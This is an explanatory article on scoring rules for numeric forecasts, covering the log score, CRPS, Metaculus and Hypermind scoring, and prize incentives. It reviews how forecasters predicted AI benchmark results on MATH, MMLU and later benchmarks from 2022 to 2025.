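log score = −ln f(s)

Here f is the forecast's density, the amount of probability per point on the scale. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over 40 points has a density of 0.025 and scores 3.7 if the result falls among them. Spreading it over only 20 points improves the score to 3.0 if the result is still among them. If the result falls where she gave no probability, the penalty is infinite.

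*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that if a gambler bets optimally against a bookmaker, the gap between their log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's money grows. The log score is also the only score that gives the same total whether independent events are scored one at a time or together.

However, forecasters can exploit the log score when only certain results are possible. A benchmark with 40 equally weighted tasks can only produce scores in steps of 2.5 points. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI could put a very thin, tall spike of probability density at each of the 41 possible scores and get an excellent log score. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting challenge in 2005. Organisers can prevent it by scoring the probability of each possible result instead of a density, or by using the CRPS.

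### How much a far miss costs

The log score and the CRPS are both proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, but the two penalize large misses very differently. Suppose two forecasters both expect a benchmark score of 50% and give bell-shaped distributions, the confident one with a standard deviation of 10 points and the cautious one with 20.

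| Result | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, confident | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Log score, cautious | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| CRPS, confident | 2.3 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 24.4 | 34.4 |
| CRPS, cautious | 4.7 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 29.1 |

For a bell-shaped forecast, the log penalty grows with the square of the distance between the result and the forecast's centre. Far from the centre, the CRPS grows by only about one point for each extra point of distance. If the result is 90%, the confident forecaster scores 5.3 worse than the cautious one under both rules, but she takes longer to make up the difference under the log score. Under that rule, she gains 0.7 on the cautious forecaster each time the result is exactly 50%, so she needs eight such results to make up for the miss. Under the CRPS, she gains 2.3 each time and needs three.

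The two rules can therefore disagree about which forecaster is better. If five results are exactly 50% and a sixth is 90%, the confident forecaster does better than the cautious one on the CRPS but worse on the log score. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives an example in which the log and Brier scores also rank the same forecasters differently.

In the weather example, the log score was best when the forecasts' spread was multiplied by 2.41, the largest factor for any of the scores. The CRPS was best at 1.62. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high figure to a few forecasts with almost no spread, which are penalised very heavily under the log score. They found the CRPS less sensitive to extreme cases. Metaculus, by contrast, chose the log score because it wants to forecast rare and important events well.

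The log score also gives no credit for probability placed near the result. Suppose the benchmark result is 80% and two people gave that result the same density. One put most of her probability between 75% and 79%, and the other put most of his below 40%. They get the same log score, but she gets a much better CRPS. Many respondents to a Metaculus survey found this counterintuitive, but overall opinion was fairly evenly split, so Metaculus kept the log score.

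With only a few benchmark questions, the CRPS is probably safer for ranking forecasters, because a single surprising result can determine a forecaster's average log score. The log score is more useful for identifying forecasters who gave almost no probability to a result that then happened.

### Checking calibration

Proper scores combine calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, and sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Someone who always forecasts the historical spread of yearly gains might be well calibrated but say little about this year.

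To check calibration on numeric questions, an analyst works out the percentile F(s) at which each result fell in its forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about a tenth of them in each band of ten. Uneven patterns show different faults:

- Too many near 0 and 100 mean that the distributions were too narrow.
- Too many around 50 mean that they were too wide.
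- Too many near 100 alone mean that the forecasts were too low.

This check needs many questions. Suppose one forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result 90% of the time, and another's only 75%. With ten independent questions, the first has a 74% chance of getting at least nine results inside her intervals, and the second has a 24% chance, so nine out of ten is only modest evidence of good calibration. With 100 such questions, the first would typically get about 90 inside and the second about 75, give or take three or four, so they would be easy to tell apart.

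A contest with four benchmarks provides little evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is, because even a perfectly calibrated one has a 34% chance of at least one result outside her 90% intervals.

Benchmark results are also far from independent, since one new model can set records on several tests in the same week. If each pair of results has a correlation of ρ, m questions give roughly as much information about an average as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two independent questions. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year helps much less than asking again over several years.

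### Metaculus

Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithm of the forecast density, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. It rescales each question's range to a length of 1, so a completely flat forecast has a density of 1. For a question whose result must lie inside the range, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives

baseline score = 100 × ln(density at the result) / 2

A flat forecast scores 0. A forecast with three times the flat density at the result scores +55, and one with a tenth of the flat density scores about −115. If results beyond the range are possible, the flat forecast used for comparison puts 5% of its probability beyond each open end.

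Metaculus limits how extreme these scores can be. It adds a density of 0.01 everywhere and caps the height of the curve at about 35, so baseline scores on numeric questions run from −230 to +183. A forecaster who gave no probability to the correct result therefore loses about 230 points instead of an infinite number.

When the result lands beyond one end of a question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes/no question, using the total probability the forecaster placed beyond that end. Suppose the range stops at 60% and a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a higher result. Her forecast gets the same score whether the result is 61% or 95%. The choice of range therefore matters a lot when benchmark results might improve suddenly, because forecasters get no credit for predicting how far past the end the result will be.

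A forecaster's peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores on the same question. If three people have log scores of −1, 1 and 2 (higher being better), their peer scores are −250, +50 and +200. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. They allow for difficult questions, since a surprising result lowers everyone's log score, but a positive peer score shows only that a forecaster did better than the others on average.

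Both scores are averages over the time a question is open. A forecast counts until the forecaster changes it, and the time before their first forecast counts as 0. The Metaculus question about MATH was open for 1,115 days, so someone who forecast only for the last 30 days and scored +150 throughout would have averaged about +4. Time averaging therefore rewards people who were right early, which a comparison between the final forecast and the result doesn't show. Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which use only the forecast standing at one moment. For the MATH question, this was two days after it opened.

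The question "Will any system pass 80% before 2027?" can resolve early only as a yes, so forecasters might be tempted to start near 100% and lower their forecasts later. Metaculus removes this incentive by giving every forecaster a score of 0 for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. In its example, a worker has a 20% chance of losing his job this week and, if he keeps it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. If scores were averaged only up to the resolution, exaggerating in the first week would earn +68 on average and honesty +36. When the remaining time is scored as 0, exaggerating earns +48 on average and honesty +56.

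### Hypermind and the limit on width

Hypermind typically pays its forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool split across four yearly deadlines, with larger payments for the later ones. Steinhardt noted in his 2022 review that a flaw in the website sometimes limited how large a standard deviation forecasters could enter.

A limit like this can make a calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 16 points, but the website allows at most 8. Her 90% interval should extend about 26 points either side of the median, but she can only enter one that extends 13. If her beliefs are right, the result will fall outside the recorded interval 41% of the time instead of 10%.

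The limit can also shift the centre of a forecast. A forecaster might give an 80% chance to a score near 12% and a 20% chance to a breakthrough near 50%. She can't enter two separate peaks, or one curve wide enough to cover both. Under a log score, her best available bell curve is centred on the average of her beliefs, about 20%, even though she doesn't expect a result near there. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster can enter what she believes.

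Eli Lifland, who took part, later estimated how much the limit had affected his own forecasts. He thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the 2022 MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. He had not used the maximum width there, although he would have liked to add a second peak at higher scores.

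### The persuasion tournament and the AI 2025 survey

Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with superforecasters and subject experts. Participants gave percentiles on numeric questions, so an analyst can apply quantile loss directly to their answers. *AI forecasting two years in* compares Steinhardt's own forecasts with those from this tournament, Metaculus and Hypermind. The platforms' official scores would be little use here, because a Metaculus score covers years of updates, while a survey answer is a forecast from a single day. A fair comparison requires forecasts made at about the same time and scored by the same rule.

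Timing was also a problem for the AI 2025 survey, because some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards. AI Futures Project therefore reports ranks within each group as well as overall. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement. The 40 people ahead of him were 33 from the later group (12% of it) and 7 from the earlier group (5% of it), so the extra information probably helped.

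Lifland had chosen the survey's scoring method and was responsible for deciding the results, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. This was sensible because the choice between the log score and the CRPS can change who wins, and someone who makes it after seeing the results could unintentionally favour one forecaster.

### Prizes can reward overconfidence

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly, but someone who wants to come first may do better by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. One thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening and the other thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins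 if the event happens, so she thinks she has an 80% chance.

The temptation is even greater in a large contest with a numeric question. Suppose 100 people all believe that a benchmark score will be around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If they all report this, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random draw to break the tie. If one of them instead reports a standard deviation of 5 points, her expected log score worsens by 0.8, but she beats the other 99 whenever the result is within 6.8 points of 70%, which she believes has a 50% chance of happening.

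The winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball told the competition website Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Adding more questions doesn't always restore honesty. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) studies a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rest know nothing. Weak forecasters may exaggerate in the hope of a lucky win. The best forecaster has the opposite incentive, because moderate answers make her score less variable and protect her lead. If the true probabilities are all 90% or 10%, she can do better by reporting 70% or 30%, however many questions there are. Monroe and colleagues also found a case in which two contestants stay nearly honest, because each has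 a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will report.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize and a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. They proposed a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance and gains or loses half the difference between their scores. If they report 80% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so their chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. Both do best by reporting honestly, but the better forecaster gains very little from a single question. Another version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which identifies the best forecaster more reliably as the number of questions grows.

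Metaculus adds up each person's peer scores across a tournament and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. People with a negative total get nothing. In one tournament, a total of 4,020 earned $9,658 and a total of 2,737 earned $4,477, so a 47% higher score earned more than twice as much money.

Squaring a forecaster's total score rewards risk, but less so as the number of questions grows. If she already has a total of T and scores x on one more question, her squared total becomes T² + 2Tx + x². When T is much larger than x, the new question affects the squared total mainly through 2Tx, which is proportional to her ordinary score, so she should forecast honestly. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions, and gives less weight to questions whose results are likely to move together. A contest on a few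 related benchmarks would discourage risk-taking less.

When Metaculus was designing its leaderboards, it tried ranking people by average peer score, but those at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now gives anyone with fewer than 40 questions a score of 0 for each one they are short.

Relative scores can also discourage cooperation. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster can improve her standing by convincing her rivals of something false. Withholding useful information would also help her, but the people who rely on the combined forecast would be worse off.

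### A score needs something to beat

A CRPS of 3 points might be excellent on a benchmark where the record has just jumped by 40 points, and poor on one where it has moved by 2 points in a year. The usual remedy is to compare the forecaster with a naive baseline on the same questions. Since a perfect forecast has a CRPS of 0, her skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average CRPS / baseline's average CRPS)

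On a skill score, a perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying scoring rule is. With the Brier score, at least, what a forecaster can gain by misreporting their beliefs becomes negligible over many independent questions.

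Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in June 2023 was close to a bell curve with a median of 73% and a standard deviation of about 14 points. The result was 69.6%, which gives the forecast a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of about 3.5.

| Baseline | Forecast | CRPS | Steinhardt's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, as a single number | 50.3% | 19.3 | 0.82 |
| Straight line, as a single number | 85.1% | 15.5 | 0.77 |
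| Straight line, with Steinhardt's spread | 85.1% | 9.5 | 0.63 |

The last comparison is the fairest, because both forecasts express the same amount of uncertainty. Part of his apparent advantage over the single-number forecasts comes from having given a range. The table covers only one question, so it illustrates the method but is not good evidence of his skill.

Metaculus' flat baseline is even easier to beat on a benchmark record. Suppose the record stands at 50% and the question's range is 0 to 100%. Half the flat forecast's probability is then on scores that are already impossible. Someone who knows only that records can't fall could spread her probability evenly from 50% to 100% and score about +35. The average baseline score on numeric questions was +13 as of late 2023, though many of those questions offer no such easy gain. A positive baseline score on a benchmark question is therefore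 weak evidence that the forecaster understands AI progress.

Comparisons are also unreliable when forecasters answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench, its running test of human and AI forecasters, originally used plain Brier scores. The institute had to change the ranking method because a forecaster with easier questions could get a better score without being more skilled.

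Forecasters who rank well on a leaderboard can look much less impressive against a demanding baseline. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters may receive the current market price, which they could simply copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Benchmark scores often have no market to copy, but extending the recent trend provides a similar baseline, since anyone can do it in a few minutes.

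## How did forecasters do on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023?

Forecasters badly underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU in 2022. In 2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came close on both, but forecasters on Hypermind, which had hosted the original contest, were again far too low on MMLU.

Steinhardt's research group commissioned that contest in August 2021, with money from Open Philanthropy. Participants forecast what the record score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what a person is doing with an object in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness as the share of small images that a system still classifies correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

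The prizes totaled $30,000, including those for two further questions about computing power. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but apparently anyone could enter, so the contest was not a reliable test of how well people with strong forecasting records predict.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress and wrote that the forecast for the later years "still just seems wild to me". Eli Lifland, a participant, also expected less progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU.

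### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

On MATH, the crowd expected a gain of 5.8 points, but the record rose by 43.4 points. Part of the gap comes from the percentage scale, on which low scores move slowly, but even in log-odds the rise was nearly four times what the crowd had expected. The result was close to the crowd's forecast for June 2025, about three years early.

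Forecasters could see their error on MMLU well before the deadline. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, compared the model's score with the contest's forecasts. The score was higher than both the forecast for June 2022 and the 63.4% forecast for June 2023.

It's harder to say how much faster MMLU scores rose than the crowd expected, because accounts of the starting score differ. Planned Obsolescence starts from GPT-3's 44%. Lifland gave the record as 49.8% when he made his forecasts, and a leaderboard that Steinhardt later reproduced lists a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 at 53.9%. Depending on which starting score is right, scores rose about two to four times as fast as the crowd's forecast implied.

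The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The true chance was probably somewhat higher, because better language models raised both scores.

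Both vision results fell within the range the crowd considered plausible. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because he considers robustness a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure capability. But a 3.8-point miss on a single benchmark is weak evidence that safety is falling behind.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

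The MATH record came from Google's Minerva. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which he published in July 2022, Steinhardt lists the changes that made it so much better than earlier systems:

- Google built it on PaLM, a very large language model that it had announced in April. The full-sized Minerva, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion.
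- In the extra technical text for its training, Google kept the mathematical formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often left out.
- Google used chain-of-thought prompting, which had raised PaLM's score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems by about 40 points.
- Majority voting added almost 17 points.

Without the vote, Minerva would have scored about 34%. That is still above the crowd's forecast for June 2024, so the voting alone does not explain the miss.

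Google announced the score on the day the question resolved, apparently by coincidence. The forecasters were unlucky with the date, because if Google had waited a day, their forecast would have been only about 6 points too high. But the score would still have far exceeded their 21% forecast for June 2023 a year early, so a delay would only have hidden their mistake for a while.

### Were the forecasters just not trying?

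The prizes gave people little reason to work hard. Steinhardt estimated that the average participant would earn about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. The 2022 forecasts paid less, because only $3,000 of the $30,000 in prizes was for that year. If the six questions shared it equally, each had $500, or less than $10 per participant.

The fixed prize pool also discouraged people from sharing arguments. Lifland found very little discussion on the question pages, though he posted his own reasoning. Hypermind's limit on the width of forecasts may also have contributed to Lifland's misses, but he thought it could explain the one on MMLU much more easily than the one on MATH.

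Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast, which avoided most of these problems. He chose the group for its good track record and its interest in AI. It had finished first in two seasons on the forecasting site INFER, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*. The group made its forecast with a tool that accepted a distribution of any shape.

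Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the record MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years after Minerva. Steinhardt did not ask the group about 2022, but it would presumably have given a much smaller chance of such a score that year.

General scepticism about AI is not a good explanation either. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere (2023) describes his own group, Samotsvety, as relatively bullish on transformative change from AI.

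Samotsvety was also less optimistic than the poorly paid Hypermind crowd, whose central forecast for June 2025 was 52%. Better pay, careful selection and a better tool did not produce a better forecast. This is only one question, and the two groups overlapped, since Lifland belonged to Samotsvety. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the miss mainly on lack of effort.

A better excuse is that forecasters had few results to go on. In 2021, the only MATH scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, used without step-by-step reasoning or majority voting. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would probably need better algorithms. They were right about the need for new methods, but those methods arrived within 16 months.

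So little evidence is a good reason for a low median, but also for a wide interval. One reader of Steinhardt's review argued that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, because few people had tried the benchmark and nobody knew what a serious attempt would achieve. The reader cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to arguing with hindsight, but anyone looking for similar cases in 2021 could have found the LAMBADA result.

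A forecaster can build a strong track record on ordinary questions and still give too little probability to sudden jumps like this. Sempere gives the example of an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. It will take 50 years on average to occur, and until then people who say 0% will score slightly better than people who correctly say 2%. He also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of comparatively slow technological change.

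Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. He himself had expected slower progress than they did, and he thought his colleagues expected less than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was far too hard for models. This is mostly his impression, because researchers had not registered forecasts that anyone could check. He encouraged them to do so for the next year.

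### The second round

By July 2022, forecasters had seen the surprising results. Those on Hypermind could revise their forecasts for June 2023, and Metaculus opened its own versions of the questions. Steinhardt published his forecasts and his reasoning on 17 July. The table gives the median forecasts for June 2023.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
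| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were within 5 points of the actual scores on both benchmarks. Hypermind's July median forecast was 5.5 points too low on MATH and 13.9 points too low on MMLU.

In July, Steinhardt had pointed out that Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low, since a model with the combined strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would already score 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to adjust, a month longer than Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd he compared himself with. Even so, *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the result was far outside their final distribution. Google's Flan-PaLM beat their July median within a few months, so that forecast would have been too low even without GPT-4.

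On MATH, by contrast, Steinhardt judged that Hypermind had beaten both him and Metaculus. Its distribution was narrower than theirs and still contained the result. Over the two years, three of the four MATH and MMLU results fell outside Hypermind's intervals.

Comments on the review suggest two reasons for the second miss on MMLU. One reader wondered whether some people had never updated their 2021 forecasts. Old forecasts would have pulled the median down, because the crowd's original forecast of 63.4% was below the record Chinchilla had already set. A participant recalled that the website displayed the current scores, and suspected that less informed forecasters had stayed too close to them. The median was only 5 points above the record, which fits both explanations, but nobody seems to have tested either.

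Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* told its forecasters that the 2022 result had been well outside the earlier forecasters' intervals. That may have encouraged them to expect more progress, though Hypermind's forecasters had just as much reason to know about the miss.

Some people who could have corrected the crowd already knew the answer but were not free to reveal it. The participant who mentioned the display had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public, and so stayed out of the MMLU question. Another commenter defended this decision, arguing that OpenAI's employees and early testers have a duty not to reveal such information through a prediction market.

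### Steinhardt's ranking

Steinhardt ranked five forecasters or groups on their MATH and MMLU forecasts. He put Metaculus first, only slightly ahead of himself. Next came the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then the tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind.

The tournament's participants had not forecast scores for June 2023. They had been asked about 2024 and 2030, and in August 2023 neither result was known. Steinhardt therefore compared their 2024 forecasts with the current Metaculus forecast for 2024, which had a median of 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. He worked out how likely Metaculus considered a result above each group's 95th percentile:

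| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | – |

A group that agreed with the Metaculus crowd about the highest scores would have had a figure of 5%. The higher figures suggest that the superforecasters, and to a lesser extent the experts, underestimated the chance of very good results.

Steinhardt used Metaculus because its forecast had an extra year of information and the crowd had just done well. That is reasonable, but it means he judged two of the groups against a later forecast from a competitor in the same ranking. If the Metaculus crowd had been too optimistic about 2024, the superforecasters would have looked worse than they deserved. Even the Metaculus forecast gave a 75% chance that the MATH result would not exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

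Steinhardt and the experts also differed little on MATH, with medians for 2024 of 80.7% and 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, which was enough to reduce the figure in the table from 15% to 7%. He attributed the difference to having practised calibration more.

The groups also had different information. Many forecasts in the tournament's first stage came in at about the time Google announced Minerva. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was then 55%, less than 5 points above Minerva's score. They raised it later, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's review of the first round as a warning against underestimating progress. So their final forecasts do not show what they would have predicted on their own.

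Steinhardt ranked the forecasters, including himself, by comparing their distributions and judging which looked best, without calculating a proper score for each. With only two benchmarks, a different scoring rule could easily change the order, particularly for Hypermind, which he thought did best on MATH and worst on MMLU. He acknowledged that the sample was small, and both results came from GPT-4.

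Later evidence supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave the actual outcomes on both benchmarks more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

This reversed Steinhardt's 2022 impression that experts were worse than generalist forecasters. He suspected this was partly because experts who choose to register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't. He also thought effort mattered, since his earlier impression came from casual conversations, while the tournament's experts had given formal numbers with a small financial reward for accuracy.

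### What happened to the questions for 2024 and 2025

The contest's final two deadlines were June 2024 and June 2025, but neither Hypermind nor Metaculus appears to have published the official results. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed to new forecasts on 29 June 2025 and was due to resolve two months later, but it was still unresolved in October.

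The separate Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% in January 2025. If the same score counted for June, the missing June result on MATH would be at least 94.8%.

| MATH record in | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | no official result |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

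The 2021 crowd's forecast for June 2025 was therefore at least 42 points too low, even though Steinhardt had found it surprisingly high. The Metaculus median from July 2022 was much closer but still at least 6 points too low. The median for 2023 had been slightly too high, so a nearly correct forecast one year ahead did not mean that the crowd had the longer trend right.

In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected MMLU scores of 88% in June 2024 and 93% in June 2025. The 93% forecast astonished Steinhardt because it implied that a single model would match specialists across a wide range of written exams. Leading models have since passed 90%, so the forecast was at least roughly right, but its exact error is unknown because there is no official result.

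Metaculus' final forecasts were more accurate, but by then the questions were much easier. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH in September 2024, before the Metaculus question on MATH closed with a median forecast of 95%. Forecasters mainly had to decide whether that score would count and whether anyone would beat it in the last few months.

The same was true of MMLU in 2023. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* had a final median forecast of 86.6% for June. The result was 86.4%, but OpenAI had already published that score with GPT-4 in March. The July 2022 forecast of about 82% is a much better test of how well the crowd could predict scores a year ahead.

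Both benchmarks are now saturated. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, note that models score above 90% on MMLU, which limits what it can measure, and offer a harder exam to replace it. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, the record had reached 97.3% by early 2025. Vals AI, a company that tests models, now lists its own 500-problem version of MATH as archived.

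## Do human forecasters beat a plain extrapolation?

Human forecasters do not reliably beat a plain extrapolation. The broadest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions in 2022 about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants beat neither a no-change rule, which repeats the current value, nor a trend rule, which extends the recent trend.

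The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Sempere noted that anyone who assigns unlikely events zero probability scores slightly better than a careful forecaster until one of those events happens.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend.

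Averaging forecasts removes only part of the error. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a bias b that everyone shares and an independent individual error with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error is b² + σ² for one person and b² + σ²/n for the average of n people. Averaging 100 forecasts therefore removes 99% of the variance from individual errors but none of the shared bias.

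### The tournament's AI questions

The participants did share a bias on AI. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions the institute highlights.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

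For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the result. If so, the results fell between the 57th and 79th percentiles of the experts' forecasts and between the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters'. All three would be inside a 90% interval but above both groups' medians. The olympiad was a bigger surprise, because AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 and the superforecasters had given that about a 1 in 43 chance.

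The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but not necessarily because they understood it better. Experts may tend to expect fast change in their own field. Climate experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

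The finding about naive baselines is hard to apply to AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. The institute's summary compares people with the rules on all subjects together, and describes the trend rule only as extrapolating the current trend. On MATH, the result would have depended almost entirely on how and when someone extrapolated. Just before Google announced Minerva's score in June 2022, the trend pointed to about 7% for 2024. A straight line drawn in July at Steinhardt's rate of 2.9 points a month passed 100% before the end of 2023. The tournament ran from June to October, so participants made forecasts both before and after the announcement.

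The no-change rule would have done badly. Its forecast for MATH would have stayed at 50.3%, but OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024. One of the institute's main explanations for the rules' success, that the quantities being forecast changed slowly, does not apply to benchmark scores.

### The AI 2025 survey

The AI 2025 survey is a better test for benchmarks, because it covered five of them with the same deadline. Its 421 respondents came mainly from the AI Digest newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

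| Benchmark | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

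Two of the benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025.

The crowd beat the no-change rule. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, its median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. Repeating the best valid scores from the end of 2024 (62%, 45%, 24.5% and 24%) would have been off by about 30 points.

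The comparison with a fitted trend is much closer. For almost the same date, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, both slightly more accurate than the crowd's forecasts, but their RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was far less accurate than the crowd's.

The survey's background material allows a rough extrapolation for OSWorld. Binksmith and colleagues list a best score of 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. A straight line through those two scores gives 43% for the end of 2025, and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% gives 53%. The crowd's forecast of 60% was closer to the result than either extrapolation.

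But the crowd would have lost to the same sigmoid if the 24.5% record had come in October instead of December, because the curve would then have risen faster and given about 70%. OSWorld's tasks also changed in mid-2025, so the result is not strictly comparable with the scores that forecasts were based on.

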